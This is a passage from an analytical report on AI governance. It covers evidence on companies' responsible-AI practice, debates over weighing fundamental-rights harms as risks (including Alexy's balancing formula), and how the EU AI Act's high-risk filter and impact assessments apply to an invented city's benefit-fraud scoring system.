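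Even with these limits, the results give little reason to trust vaguer promises. The companies made specific, public commitments to the White House, and more than a year later outsiders could confirm only about half of what they had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success and require companies to report on their progress, perhaps after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each commitment alongside what the company has done about it.

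A company's choice of words is a less reliable guide to its conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of the 424 web articles contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The 2024 articles mentioned safety 687 times, risk 386 times and ethics seven times. The article that mentioned ethics most announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title included the word.

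Wilfley and colleagues connect these findings with ethics-washing, but the counts are better evidence that OpenAI now describes its responsibilities in the risk framework's terms. A company that wanted to look ethical without changing anything would presumably use the word more often, and OpenAI also had the highest score on the White House commitments. The change in language could matter to the invented city's claimants, because staff who think mainly about safety may not ask who is harmed by the errors of a system that is working as intended.

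### What 161 studies of practitioners found

Research inside companies gives a more favourable picture. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, though the review is often critical of companies.

In the earlier studies, many developers didn't regard fairness as relevant to their work. Testing for bias depended on a few enthusiasts or followed a public scandal. From 2023, researchers more often found specialist jobs in responsible AI, established procedures for fairness testing, and performance targets that included documentation. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

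Voluntary texts deserve some of the credit. American and British practitioners often said they first recognised the importance of responsible AI when their employers introduced internal policies on it. Australian practitioners mentioned their government's AI Ethics Principles, and some companies have built NIST's voluntary framework into their procedures. So principles do reach the people who build AI, and they have helped create jobs dedicated to applying them.

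These people can often do little to apply the principles. More than 120 of the studies reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training. A similar number found that companies put building and releasing products ahead of this work, and more than 100 found the available guidance too abstract for daily use. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them and used the results to defend their model. Others deleted people's sex from the data and assumed they had dealt with the bias. The invented city's supplier would make the same mistake if it deleted ethnic origin and kept the postcodes.

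Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing its decisions. They compare this with how employers responded to anti-discrimination laws in the United States, creating personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith even where the underlying practices stayed the same. The comparison is an argument against vague laws as much as against voluntary principles.

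It's also hard to separate the effect of principles from the effect of law. European practitioners were consistently more aware of the issues than others, and often credited the General Data Protection Regulation. Many companies wrote policies and hired specialists because they expected regulation, before any was enforceable. Much of the improvement came after 2022, when the EU was negotiating and then adopting the AI Act, so some of what looks voluntary was probably preparation for the Act.

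The 161 studies relied mostly on what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106, with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies used controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. People who agree to discuss responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do. Their accounts are fairly good evidence that new jobs and procedures exist, since interviewees are unlikely to make these up, but much weaker evidence that the resulting systems treat people better.

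### Is there a gap between principle and practice?

Most of this research describes a gap between agreed principles and what companies do. Some researchers reject this description. Ruster and Davis found in fieldwork at three AI start-ups that principles and practices develop together (discussed in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026, *Engaged AI Governance*). On this view, people work out what fairness requires while they are choosing data and fixing problems, rather than applying a finished principle.

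In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a November preprint, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) chose a field where greed couldn't easily explain bad decisions. They interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for combating human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, software developers and members of civil society groups. Everyone wanted to stop exploitation, but they disagreed about what that required. For instance, an investigator may want evidence for a prosecution, while a support worker may put the victim's safety first.

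Some of the most important ethical choices in this field look like technical ones. Developers have used certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features appear in advertisements by consenting sex workers. A developer who decides to count such a feature is also deciding whom the police may investigate. An ethics review of the finished system could easily miss this. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe how somebody has to notice a concern, judge it important, act on it and build the answer into the system, and how the concern can be lost at any of these steps.

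This helps explain how well-meaning people could have built the invented city's system. An engineer who sees a postcode as a useful predictor doesn't think she is being unfair, so another reminder about fairness won't change her mind. She needs to hear from someone who knows where the city's minority lives, and one of them needs the authority to change the data, but a company with sincere principles may provide neither.

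Fourteen interviews can't show how common this is, and commercial pressure remains a good explanation for many failures at ordinary companies. Researchers who reject the idea of a gap still need to measure results. Do-Ngoc and Carmel themselves ask whether a concern ends up in the finished system, which is much the same as asking whether a principle had any effect.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos observed the process at a start-up where Jarvers is the AI governance officer. The company's products aren't high-risk under the AI Act, but its managers chose to prepare for the high-risk duties. The company already had an international certificate for managing AI responsibly, though such a certificate doesn't specify what the law requires of each product. Jarvers took 14 requirements from the Act and asked the development team how it could meet them.

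The developers prioritised requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and saw requirements about proving compliance as box-ticking. The result suggests a limit to what goodwill can achieve, although the study covered only one small company and its own governance officer ran it. Developers who already know how a system works have little use for proof of compliance, but a benefit claimant or an inspector may have no other way to judge it.

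### Evidence that would settle it

A controlled experiment inside a company would be far more informative than another set of interviews. Suppose the invented city's supplier has 60 product teams and randomly divides them into three groups of 20. The first group gets a fairness principle, the second gets the same principle and a manager who can stop an unfair product from going on sale, and the third gets neither. After a year, outsiders would measure the error rates of each team's systems. If only the teams with the manager had improved, the result would support Mittelstadt's emphasis on accountability. If the teams with the principle alone had also improved, the result would suggest that the ACM experiment underestimated the effect of principles.

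Researchers can't randomly choose which companies sign the White House commitments, but they could compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, before and after the signing. They would need access to internal records, because public documents contain only what a company chooses to disclose. The most useful records would be of decisions that cost the company money, such as a delayed release or a profitable feature that managers dropped because it broke a principle. Reporting a model's strengths is weaker evidence because it requires no sacrifice.

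The AI Act offers another test, because from December 2027 it will require suppliers of listed high-risk systems to do things that many have already promised to do voluntarily. If most of them start comparing error rates only as the deadline approaches, their promises had little effect. Suppliers that started years earlier may have been keeping their promises or preparing for the law. Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing those suppliers with similar companies that sell nothing in the EU, but they would need to collect the figures before the duties apply.

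## Can the violation of a right be weighed as a risk?

The AI Act requires suppliers to estimate the probability and severity of risks to fundamental rights, much as an engineer would assess the risk of a boiler exploding. Lawyers, however, usually treat whether a right has been violated as a yes-or-no question. Scholars disagree about whether it makes sense to assess rights violations as risks.

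In *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, Yeung and Bygrave (2021) call the idea of a "risk to rights" inherently questionable. They were writing about the General Data Protection Regulation, which uses similar language. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they see fundamental rights as moral boundaries that are seriously wrong to cross without justification. They accept that some violations are worse than others, as reading five years of someone's diaries is worse than reading one letter, but they deny that anyone can simply rank violations on a scale from trivial to serious.

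Ordinary risk assessment counts units lost. Yeung and Bygrave borrow the example of purifying a lake that holds 100 fish with a technology that is toxic to them. An assessor who expects 20% of the fish to die can compare the loss of 20 fish with the benefit of clean water. The same arithmetic is harder to accept for the 3,500 honest people whom the invented city flags. The city owes each of them a justification, and the fact that most claimants are unaffected isn't one.

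Yeung and Bygrave would still consider risk, but only after asking whether a planned use of data would clearly violate a right, as when smart home assistants continuously record a household's conversations to target advertising. In their view such a plan is already unlawful, so its risk does not need to be scored. If it is uncertain whether a plan would violate a right, they would require stricter safeguards for more probable and more severe violations. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, reply that this gives an assessor little guidance, because someone still has to decide which violations are clear and how close a borderline plan comes to them.

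Gasiola and colleagues think protecting rights and measuring risks are compatible, since legislators who scale their rules to risk need a way to tell which systems threaten rights most. Whether this works depends on how the assessor combines probability with severity, and Gasiola and colleagues argue for looking at severity first.

### A common nuisance and a rare disaster

The simplest way to combine the two is to calculate expected risk. The assessor lists the harms a system might cause, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds up the results:

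Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

E is a possible harm, P(E) is its probability, s(E) is its severity, and Σ means the sum over every harm on the list. The result is a kind of average, so a disaster can add little to it if the disaster is rare.

Suppose the invented city has two other systems, each of which can cause only one kind of harm. One books appointments and often gives people the wrong time. The other allocates emergency housing and very rarely leaves a family on the street. The severity figures are also invented.

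| Invented system | Probability | Severity | Expected risk | Expected risk above 0.8? | Severity above 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Emergency housing | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.5 | No | Yes |

A regulator who inspects every system with an expected risk above 0.8 will inspect the appointments system and ignore the housing system. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk. Under a severity-first approach, the regulator sets a severity threshold, here 1,000, and estimates probability only for systems above it. This regulator inspects the housing system and ignores the appointments system.

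The order of the steps matters because a regulator who began with probability and dropped every harm below 0.01 would never find out how severely the housing system could harm a family. Starting with severity also saves work, since probability can be hard to measure, and a very rare harm may not have happened yet. The drawback is that the regulator overlooks common minor harms, even if they add up to something serious.

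A defender of expected risk can reasonably reply that if leaving a family on the street really is 2,500 times as bad as a wrong appointment, then a 50% chance of a wrong appointment is the greater risk. Anyone who finds that absurd should raise the severity figure. At 10,000 the two systems would score the same, and at 20,000 the housing system would score twice as high as the appointment system.

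The arithmetic is right, but it depends on telling a severity of 5,000 from one of 20,000, and nobody has a way to do that for a lost home or an unfair trial. A severity-first regulator only has to know that losing a home is among the gravest harms, which hardly anyone would dispute.

### Does the AI Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly considers the severity of harm before its probability. The ban on live facial recognition by police has exceptions, but it doesn't depend on how probable harm is. Annex III lists only uses with severe potential effects, and a provider may then try to show that its own system poses no significant risk. Some bans do mention probability. For instance, the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only if a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues read this condition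 as a second step, taken after severity has been judged.

The facial recognition example is weaker than it looks, because a regulator who multiplied probability by severity would also have banned the cameras. They scan everyone who walks past, so the interference with privacy is certain, and its severity is high. Annex III is better evidence. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman describe the risks in the draft Act as threatened rights violations that are difficult to quantify, and ask what evidence, if any, the Commission had gathered when it designed the draft. Legislators without good figures for probability could still agree that a wrong decision about someone's job or benefits is serious.

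Gasiola and colleagues combine severity with a balancing exercise. The legislator compares the threat to rights with the purpose of the system, then compares the remaining risk with the burden of regulating it, to choose the lightest tier that brings the risk down to an acceptable level. This explains why an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons but not for the weaker purpose of finding out who is bored, even if the intrusion is the same.

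They also hold that no purpose can outweigh an interference with the core of a right, a view close to Yeung and Bygrave's. But they add that if such interference is very unlikely, the system might move from the banned tier to the high-risk one.

Suppose the invented city picked one claimant in 10,000 at random and secretly listened to that claimant's household through its smart speaker. Each claimant's chance of selection would be 0.0001, the same probability as in the housing example. But with 100,000 claimants, the city would be deliberately listening to ten households. Yeung and Bygrave's boundary rules this out however few people it affects.

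For Gasiola and colleagues, the answer depends on which event the probability describes. They point out that the chance of harm in a single interaction can be tiny while the chance that somebody is harmed during the year is high, and they recommend estimating the probability under several interpretations. In the smart speaker case, the chance that the city violates somebody's privacy is 1, so a careful assessor would not treat the violation as improbable.

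Accidental violations are different from planned ones. No housing office can eliminate the chance of a disastrous mistake, whether it relies on people or software, so a rule forbidding any chance of a violation would close every office. A low probability is a good reason to tolerate the chance of an accident if the office has taken proper precautions, but it is no reason to approve a plan to violate a few people's rights.

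### Fewer people harmed, more discrimination

The wrongful flags in the invented city fall between these cases. Nobody wants to flag honest claimants, but the city knows from its own figures that it will flag thousands. Suppose the supplier offers a new design that catches the same 1,500 frauds.

| Honest claimants flagged in the invented city | Current design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1,400 (7.1%) | 2,400 (12.2%) |
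| All others | 2,100 (2.7%) | 600 (0.8%) |
| Total | 3,500 | 3,000 |
| Minority rate divided by the rate for others | 2.7 | 16 |

The new design spares 1,500 people outside the minority but flags another 1,000 within it, who are worse off as a result. The engineers' earlier change, which halved the wrongful flags, also produced a ratio of 16, but it made nobody worse off.

A regulator who gives every wrongful flag the same severity will prefer the new design, because total harm falls by a seventh. Expected risk has no term for who suffers the harm. The regulator can add one by treating a wrongful flag as worse when it falls on a minority claimant, since it also contributes to discrimination. If such a flag is 1.5 times as bad as any other, both designs score 4,200, and if it is worse than that, the regulator will prefer the current design.

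The AI Act counts violations of fundamental rights as harms, so a regulator applying it shouldn't leave discrimination out. But the Act doesn't specify whether the extra weight should be 1.2 or 2, and the ranking depends on it. The regulator would be making a moral choice by setting that weight.

A human rights lawyer will prefer the current design. Each of the 1,000 additional minority claimants has an individual rights claim, and sparing 1,500 other people doesn't resolve it. The city might try to justify the larger gap under the proportionality test, but the new design isn't necessary, because the current one catches just as many frauds with a smaller gap.

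The current design, with a ratio of 2.7, may also amount to discrimination. If it does, a lawyer who recognised only violations and non-violations could not say that the new design is worse. Most lawyers would say that it is, which suggests that they consider how serious a violation is as well as whether one has occurred.

Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, offer a way to reach the lawyer's ranking without a multiplier. They treat legal conclusions as provisional, so that new information can defeat them. For example, public safety may justify facial recognition in a public place until evidence shows that the system targets minorities. In the invented city, the fall in total flags is a reason to adopt the new design, and the figure of 12.2% defeats that reason. Nobody has to decide how many flags discrimination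 is worth, but someone must still decide how much discrimination is enough to defeat the argument, which Ferrigno and colleagues leave to judgement in context.

Someone who starts from principles again has to weigh avoiding harm against fairness. This time the new design harms the minority, so an official who understands fairness as priority for the worst-off group must object to it as unfair, as does the colleague who wants equal error rates. The only argument for it is that it produces 500 fewer flags, so most principlists would probably reject it.

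### How judges weigh a right

Those who think rights can be weighed often point out that courts already do it. Malgieri and Santos distinguish a violation, which is a yes-or-no matter, from an interference, which has degrees. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with the stranger's private life. Filming the stranger is worse, filming through a living-room window is worse still, and filming someone on the toilet is among the most serious interferences. At some point on this scale, a judge will decide that the interference has become a violation.

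European judges also use this language. In a 2020 case about retaining communications data, the EU's Court of Justice said governments must justify a limit on rights by "measuring the seriousness of the interference" and showing that the importance of the public interest matches that seriousness. In an earlier case, it had held that only the fight against serious crime could justify retaining such data.

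In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tries to show what judges do when they make such comparisons. He starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He grades both the harm and the importance as light, moderate or serious.

Alexy's easiest example is a tobacco ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. A duty to print health warnings interferes only lightly with a tobacco company's freedom to do business, and the dangers of smoking are serious, so the court upheld the duty. A complete ban on tobacco would have been a serious interference and a harder case.

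A dispute over the satirical magazine *Titanic* shows the method applied to harms that are harder to count than deaths from smoking. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, used a derogatory word for his disability. A lower court awarded him 12,000 German marks in damages, which the Constitutional Court regarded as a serious interference with free expression. It found that "born Murderer" was one of a run of silly jokes about several people and harmed the officer moderately at most, so he could not keep damages for it. The word for his disability, however, humiliated him and seriously interfered with his rights. Because the interference was serious on both sides, the Constitutional Court let the lower court's decision on that word stand.

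Alexy turns the grades into numbers, with 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. The weight of a right in a given case is the intensity of the interference divided by the importance of the reason for interfering. The right takes precedence if its weight is above 1, and the reason for limiting it takes precedence if the weight is below 1. A weight of 1 is a stalemate, where balancing doesn't determine the result.

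Suppose the invented city stops payments on the day it flags someone. For a claimant without savings this is a serious interference, which scores 4. The city's reason, to avoid a few extra payments to fraudsters, is light and scores 1. The right has a weight of 4 ÷ 1 = 4 and far outweighs the city's reason. If the city keeps paying and only investigates, the interference is perhaps moderate, which scores 2. Catching fraud is a serious aim and scores 4, so the right has a weight of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and the city may investigate.

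The full formula adds two more factors on each side:

Weight of the right = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The subscript 1 marks the right and 2 marks the competing aim. I is the intensity or importance already described. A is the abstract weight, so the right to life, for example, can count for more than a general freedom to do as one likes. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on that side. Alexy gives R a value of 1 if the assumptions are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false.

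Reliability can change the result. If the invented city has never tested whether its score finds more fraud than random checks would, it may be no more than plausible that investigations based on the score will catch fraud. With equal abstract weights, the calculation is then 2 ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a stalemate. If this is merely not evidently false, the calculation is 2 ÷ (4 × ¼) = 2, and the claimant wins. This is close to the common-sense view that officials who want to intrude on people should know that the intrusion works.

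We can also use the formula to infer judgments that a court didn't state. When the Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, it described the legislature's factual assumptions only as "maintainable", which Alexy scores at ½. Even if protecting public health was a serious aim, worth 4, the government's side could score at most 2. Since the court upheld the ban, the judges can't have considered it a serious interference with liberty, which would have scored 4.

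The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that no rational standards exist for such weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or follow custom without reflection. Alexy answers that judges publish reasons for their grades that others can criticise. Both sides of the comparison are also measured by how much they matter under the constitution. Weighing can therefore be reasoned, but two reasonable judges could still grade the same insult differently.

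In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Alexy also responds to Habermas's concern that balancing deprives rights of their force, which is much like Yeung and Bygrave's concern about risk scores. The *Titanic* case suggests that a firm limit can emerge from the weighing itself, because Alexy thinks some humiliations are so extreme that hardly any reason could justify them. But "hardly any" is weaker than "none", so someone who believes in absolute boundaries, such as the one against torture, will want the law to state them before the weighing starts.

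*Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* finds that Alexy's theory describes the German Constitutional Court's case law only partly accurately, and that it fits badly with the decisions in which the Court finds a statute unconstitutional. The formula is therefore more useful for setting out an argument than as evidence that courts calculate, which the judges in *Bridges*, for example, refused to do.

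### What the numbers can and cannot mean

Alexy's grades form an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without showing how far apart they are. "Serious" is worse than "moderate", but not by any defined amount. Alexy says that the numbers only illustrate the structure of the reasoning, and that the real premises are judgements.

The choice of numbers matters little in the simple version of the formula, where any numbers that rise from light to serious give the same winner, but it can decide the case in the full version. In the stalemate over the invented city's untested score, grading light, moderate and serious as 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4 changes the result to 2 ÷ (3 × ½), or about 1.3. The claimant then wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the facts or about what matters.

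Alexy doubles the numbers at each step because rights should resist more and more strongly as an interference becomes more intense. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub should count as wildly disproportionate, and on a nine-step version of his scale the prisoner's freedom outweighs the litter by 256 to 1. But this reason supports any steep increase, not doubling in particular, and tripling would work equally well.

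Adding up ordinal scores across people causes the same problem. Five light interferences outweigh one serious one if the three severity levels are scored 1, 2 and 4, but not if they are scored 1, 3 and 9. Calculating expected risk requires multiplication and addition, so it needs a severity scale on which the distances between levels are meaningful. An assessor who has only graded harms as low, medium or high can't calculate it, even if the final figure looks precise.

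Gasiola and colleagues favour ordinal severity for rights that have no price, and they suggest that observers could work out how courts weigh different factors by studying many decisions, as economists infer preferences from choices. If judges put privacy above profit in one case and life above privacy in another, an observer learns the order of importance but not the size of the differences. Ordinal grades are therefore hard to use in the expected-risk calculation that Gasiola and colleagues keep as part of their balancing exercise. They are enough for the severity-first step, which only requires deciding whether a harm belongs in the gravest class. This is probably the best argument for putting severity first when rights are at stake.

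Some courts award money for rights violations. In one case Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. At that rate, the invented city would owe its 3,500 wrongly flagged claimants €1.4 million, and 1,500 frauds might easily cost more. On cost alone, the wrongful flags could therefore seem worth accepting. A judge could still order the city to stop, because compensating people for a wrong doesn't entitle the city to repeat it. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission accepted that it couldn't express effects on fundamental rights in money.

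Grades can still be informative if the assessor explains them. Malgieri and Santos complain that many existing methods define severity with mere synonyms, such as "gravity" and "intensity". They propose to ask how long an infringement lasts, whether it can be reversed and how many people it could reach. They would also ask how the people affected and the wider society see it, and what it does to people's lives. The assessor rates each factor as low, medium or high and then judges the interference as a whole, which Malgieri and Santos insist is not a mathematical calculation. In the invented city, an assessor would use these questions to distinguish an investigation that ends after one phone call from one in which a claimant loses her home, although the software made the same mistake in both.

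Some researchers go further and produce scores. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes FRIAct, a tool that combines a questionnaire with a matrix of severity and probability, and calls the matrix's results "semi-quantitative". FRIAct sensibly scores each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights separately. An assessor of the invented city's new design would therefore have to record a worse score for non-discrimination, and couldn't offset it against the 500 flags avoided. The scores would still depend on somebody's judgement of severity, so they are better for identifying which rights need closer examination than for deciding whether the city may proceed.

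### Is EU law about rights or about risk?

These problems would matter less if the AI Act were not really based on rights. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that EU lawmakers use the language of rights as "rhetorical cover" for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They trace this to Europe's history of war, after which governments needed common rules to hold their economies and societies together, and granting rights was one way to keep the peace. They compare EU and American law in five fields (data privacy, cybersecurity, health care, employment and misinformation) and conclude that the EU's approach is not meaningfully based on rights.

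Mei and Sag argue against a view they attribute to most scholars in the field, and above all to the law professor Anu Bradford. In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford describes a "human-centric" European approach founded on fundamental rights and a fair marketplace, in contrast to an American model driven by markets and a Chinese one driven by the state. If Bradford is right, a country that cares about rights has a reason to copy the EU. Mei and Sag want supporters of the European rules to show that the rules work rather than rely on the prestige of the word "rights". They don't claim that American regulation is better.

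The structure of the AI Act supports Mei and Sag. Kaminski (2026), in a guide to the Act for Americans, describes its core as modelled on the EU's product safety regime, with provisions on other matters added later. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the duties with most force are auditable ones, such as technical documentation and quality systems, and enforcement depends on technical standards and market surveillance. Most of these features are also familiar from toy safety regulation.

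Product safety methods may also be poorly suited to rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that experts know much less about managing risks to fundamental rights than risks to health and safety. A supplier can test whether a toy's paint is poisonous, but there is no comparable test for whether using a fraud score violates the right to private life.

Evidence also supports Bradford's view, including the AI Act's outright bans and its right to an explanation. Oxford Law Blogs itself describes the Act's requirement for fundamental rights impact assessments as a turn towards rights. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) take a middle position. They describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights that could fail if it ignores the differences between the two traditions.

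The strongest evidence against Mei and Sag comes from the courts. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice relied on rights to strike down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to store data about everyone's communications. Most governments had supported the directive as a way to fight serious crime and terrorism. The ruling would be strange if European rights were only instruments for managing risk and preserving stability. Mei and Sag may well be right that lawmakers granted rights for the sake of stability, but citizens can still enforce those rights against lawmakers.

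Mei and Sag are therefore more convincing about the AI Act than about EU law as a whole. Suppose the invented city is in the EU and its supplier proposes the new design. Under the AI Act, the supplier must consider discrimination, but it also first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it could cite the 500 people spared. If the minority is ethnic, a claimant could challenge the design under the EU's race equality directive, which covers social security. The judge would ask why the city flags 12.2% of honest minority claimants and only 0.8% of the others, and the city could not answer by citing the lower total.

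## Who assesses a system, and who can challenge the result?

How well a framework protects people depends partly on who applies it. The supplier of the invented city's fraud score might accept a design that flags 12.2% of honest minority claimants, while a judge might call that discrimination. The AI Act leaves most of the early decisions to the organisations it regulates. A provider can decide that its own system isn't high-risk, and for most listed uses it also checks its own compliance. The organisation that uses the system, known as the deployer, assesses the effect on people's rights. Regulators and courts usually get involved later, if at all.

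### The filter

A system with a use listed in Annex III normally counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act, often called the filter, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the provider makes this judgement itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, a provider can use the filter for a system that does one of four things:

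- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files or translating documents.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the filter. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their behaviour. The invented city's score predicts which claimants are committing fraud, so its supplier can't use the filter. In its draft guidance on law enforcement, the European Commission reaches the same conclusion about software that estimates for a criminal court how likely someone is to reoffend. But the Commission would let a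 provider use the filter for a program that only checks whether a probation officer has completed every field of a risk assessment form.

The filter matters most for systems that look like clerical aids. Suppose the invented city buys a program that reads claimants' payslips and enters their income on a form for a caseworker. The supplier could describe this as preparatory work. But if the program reads €180 as €1,800 and the caseworker trusts the form, a family could lose its benefits.

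*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. One of its examples is software that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help officials work out which country the person comes from. A provider might class this as preparatory, yet an uncorrected mistake could lead officials to refuse someone asylum.

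A provider that uses the filter must write down its reasoning before selling the system, show it to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but shortened the database entry. Providers no longer have to submit a summary of their reasons or a list of the countries where the system is available. The public can still see which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but not why it thought the condition applied. The European Parliament and Council call the shorter entry more proportionate, but it can't save providers much work, since they must write out their reasons anyway.

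The change may also make abuse harder to detect. The Commission must delete any of the four conditions if reliable evidence shows that keeping it would weaken people's protection. Researchers and campaigners could have gathered some of that evidence by comparing providers' reasons, but now only the authorities can request the full reasons.

The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) says they could make the filter narrower than many providers expect. But the guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.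 Until it does, a provider's view of what counts as "preparatory" will usually stand unless a national authority re-examines the system. An authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### What the city must assess

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a listed high-risk system. The same duty applies to private organisations that provide public services, which Recital 96 links to fields such as education, health care and housing, and to organisations that use AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A private employer that sorts CVs with AI doesn't normally need to carry out this assessment, even though the system is high-risk.

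The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out six things the assessment must contain. The right-hand column shows what the invented city might write.

| Required content | The invented city's answer |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | The score selects 5,000 claimants for investigation |
| How long and how often | Once a year, for three years |
| Who is likely to be affected | All 100,000 claimants, particularly the minority |
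| Specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful investigations, lost income, a higher error rate for the minority |
| Human oversight | An investigator reviews the file before any payment stops |
| What happens if the harm occurs | A named official handles complaints and repays lost benefits within a week |

This exercise could help, because an official who fills in the fourth row has to think about the error rates. But the proportionality test would also require the city to show that it needs the score and that a less intrusive method would fail, and this exercise doesn't. The city sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI systems, and can then go ahead without anyone's approval.

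The city doesn't have to consult claimants. Ferrigno and colleagues describe a six-week period in which equality bodies and others could comment, but the enacted article doesn't include this period. The city must put a summary of its findings in the EU database, but it doesn't have to publish the full assessment.

The duty applies only to the first use, although the city must update the assessment if it considers that something has changed. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the supplier. Reusing an assessment saves effort, but it could hide the problem with postcodes. A supplier that tested its score in a city where the minority lived in every district would have found a much smaller gap.

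The 2026 amendment also changed how this assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment that many organisations must already complete. Under the original Article 27, the new assessment was to "complement" the older one. Deployers may now refer to the older document or copy the relevant parts of it, and the Commission's AI Office must write a questionnaire that allows for this. This avoids duplicate work, but a good answer about data security doesn't show whether the city's investigations discriminate.

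### What providers and deployers do now

FRA's researchers asked people who may soon have to make these judgements how they assess their systems now. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, they interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. These 38 interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The researchers also heard from 18 members of the public in focus groups and separate interviews.

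None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They were generally aware of risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, and FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in a similar study in 2020. But they often missed the rights most relevant to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Providers of software that assesses children's reading often didn't consider how it might affect a child's education.

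Many providers relied on human oversight to prevent harm, but FRA points out that the people overseeing a system may trust it too much or fail to notice its mistakes. In the invented city, an investigator who believed every flag would be wrong seven times out of ten. Interviewees also mentioned bias testing, data protection measures and outside audits, but FRA found little evidence about which measures work. A city could therefore, in good faith, list measures in its assessment that have no effect.

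Some interviewees disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. FRA also cites a 2023 review in which the German organisation Applied AI couldn't classify 40% of more than 100 business systems. Legislators added the filter after that review, which gives providers one more judgement to make.

The FRA study is small. Its 38 interviews covered 25 combinations of country and field, or about one and a half for each. The focus groups and interviews with the public didn't cover benefits. The researchers also finished their fieldwork before any organisation had to comply with the high-risk duties, and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. The results may therefore be a poor guide to what organisations will do once those duties apply.

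People can also protect a right without naming it. A teacher who worries that a program will put a child in the wrong class is thinking about the right to education, whatever she calls it. The finding that nobody had a structured assessment is harder to explain away, because it concerns what the organisations did rather than the words they used.

### How to find no risk by not looking

A provider may assess a system poorly out of ignorance, but it may also have an incentive to do so. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whatever interpretation of risk keeps a system in a lower tier. One way to do this is to collect very little data. If a provider estimates the probability of a harm from how often it has observed that harm, a harm it has never observed gets a probability of zero. Multiplying probability by severity then gives a risk of zero, however severe the harm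 would be.

Suppose one in 500 of the people the invented city flags loses their home as a result. A supplier that follows up only 50 of them has about a 90% chance of finding no such case, since (499/500)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90, and it can then report a probability of zero. A more careful supplier that followed up all 5,000 could expect to find about ten cases, so it would report a higher risk for an equally dangerous system.

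Other ways of estimating probability would give less reward for ignorance. All three of these estimates use the same 50 cases.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 ÷ 50 | 0 |
| Bayesian estimate | (0 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) | 1.9% |
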